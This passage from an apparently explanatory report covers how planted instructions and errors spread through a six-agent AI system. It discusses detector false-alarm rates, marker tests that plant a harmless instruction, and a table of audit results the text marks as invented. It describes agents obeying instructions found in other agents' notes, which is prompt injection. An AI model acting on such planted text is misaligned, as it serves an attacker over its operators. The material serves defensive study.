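Alarms are also less useful when cascades are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a cascade, and a detector catches 90% of cascades but raises a false alarm in 7% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 90 cascades and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 79 would be real. Luo and colleagues tested roughly equal numbers of normal and risk runs, so their scores don't reflect this problem.

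The small steps that make up a cascade are common. Agents copy a wrong figure, or follow an instruction in somebody else's note, many times for each case that ends badly. A firm can collect these near misses and run as many marker tests as its budget allows. If a marker travels along a route that the graph leaves out, the graph is wrong about exposure, even if no serious cascade has ever followed that route.

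Ordinary errors are a less reliable guide to how far a serious failure would spread. An agent that copies a harmless order code may refuse a harmful instruction, and an attacker may find wording that gets past agents that ignored the code. A marker containing a request for a harmless action, such as adding a particular word to a subject line, is a closer test of whether agents follow instructions. These tests can help a firm choose between graphs and find missing edges, but they can't reliably estimate the probability of a disaster.

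### What to publish with the graph

Readers can't judge a graph from the picture and a list of top agents. They also need the rules behind it and the results of any tests. For the six-agent system, the report might look like this, again with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A planted instruction that starts with M |
| Nodes | One for each persistent agent, however many copies of it are running |
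| Edges | From sender to recipient for each message, and from writer to reader for each note read; one contact is enough |
| Period | 1 to 30 September |
| Known gaps | No read logs before 8 September; people who email M are not in the graph |
| Audit result | Readers confirmed 11 of 12 edges and had no log for the other; they found no link in the 19 ordered pairs without an edge |
| Prediction test | The marker reached 2.70 agents on average over 40 runs, against a prediction of 3.16 |
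| Conclusions that changed with the rule | O has the greatest reach if only messages count, and M does if the store counts too |

The last row is probably the most useful one for a firm that can guard only one agent, though analysts may be tempted to leave it out because it makes the ranking look less certain. If analysts also publish the event records, with private text removed, other people can redraw the graph under a rule the analysts didn't consider.
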